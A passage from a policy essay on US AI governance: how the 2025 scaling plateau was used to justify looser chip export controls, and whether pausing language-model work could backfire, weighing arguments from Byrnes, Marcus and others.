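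Executive action is faster but easier to undo. The Biden administration issued a rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips in January 2025, and the Trump administration repealed it in May. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework that asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it still had not published the text a month later. The government's testing centre now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) found that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. People worried about its independence. A reputation for honest testing takes years to build, and the centre will need one to test hospital software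 as much as to test superintelligence.

### What Washington did with the plateau

The disappointment over GPT-5 in August 2025 tested the argument in practice. Within days, Sacks declared the doomers wrong. His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent general intelligence "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Marcus wrote in *The New York Times* that governments should rethink policies built on inflated expectations, but did not mention in the article that he expected general intelligence in about a decade. *Transformer* expressed concern at the time that policymakers would see preparing for transformative AI as less urgent.

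The plateau was used most clearly as an argument in the debate over chip exports. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to license exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) defended the decision in February. It argued that strict controls made sense if superintelligence was a few years away and needed the best American chips, because a short delay for China would then decide the race. But it said scaling "seems to have hit a wall", so the controls would only shut American firms out of the world's largest chip market.

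Part of that case did not depend on a plateau. Chinese companies had built good models on Chinese chips, and the licences limited volume and carried a 25% fee. But the claim that language models had hit a wall was wrong, as the rest of 2026 showed. It would have been a poor reason even if they had stalled, because the same chips could train many of the likely successors. A government can revise its forecast later, but it would have much more trouble recovering the chips.

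Neither Sacks's post nor the Brookings commentary suggested using the time saved by worrying less about superintelligence to deal with fraud or discrimination. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 Sacks was treating pessimism about AI as a way for America to lose the race. In Washington, then, the claim that danger was distant served mainly as a reason to do less about AI in general, which would appall many people who make the argument out of concern for present harms.

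Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that the American left would normally care about a technology that could upend billions of livelihoods, but has convinced itself that AI is something to mock and ignore, and so has ceded the debate to the right. People who tell legislators that AI barely works will find it harder to persuade them that it needs strong rules.

### Could a pause backfire?

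If the critics are right, the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 to prevent a catastrophe might do damage. Byrnes objected that, if the obstacle is a missing idea, researchers kept from scaling would look for that idea instead.

One of several objections from Byrnes's readers was that holding back language models would also slow the search for their successor, because researchers use them as tools. Byrnes agreed that there were considerations on both sides and said he wasn't very confident about how they balanced out. The objection is stronger now that researchers rely so much on agents. Another reader guessed that plenty of people were already looking for new algorithms without talking about it, in which case a pause would add fewer people to the search than Byrnes feared. OpenAI's turn to reasoning models when its pretraining stalled gives some support to Byrnes's view.

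Byrnes also worried about credibility. People blame politicians who prepare for a disaster that doesn't come, even when preparing was sensible. If governments paused work on language models that would never have become dangerous, the pause would look like a false alarm, and it might be harder to get another when a successor to these models appeared. A reader replied that governments could avoid this by stating the pause's purpose beforehand. If it was to let safety research catch up, people could judge the pause by the research, and there was still a lot of easy work to do on understanding what goes on inside a network.

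Byrnes would prefer secrecy. He asks researchers not to publish ideas that could lead to transformative AI, and asks their managers not to base promotion on publications. He doubts that this would gain much time, "maybe a bit". Of the measures in the table, secrecy conflicts most with AlgorithmWatch's demand for accountability and with LeCun's plan to publish his company's findings.

Marcus wants a boycott to push the industry either to make language models reliable or to go back to "square one" and build something more predictable. If it worked, many talented people would start looking for a successor to language models. Marcus would welcome that because he expects the successor to be safer, but Byrnes expects it to kill us.
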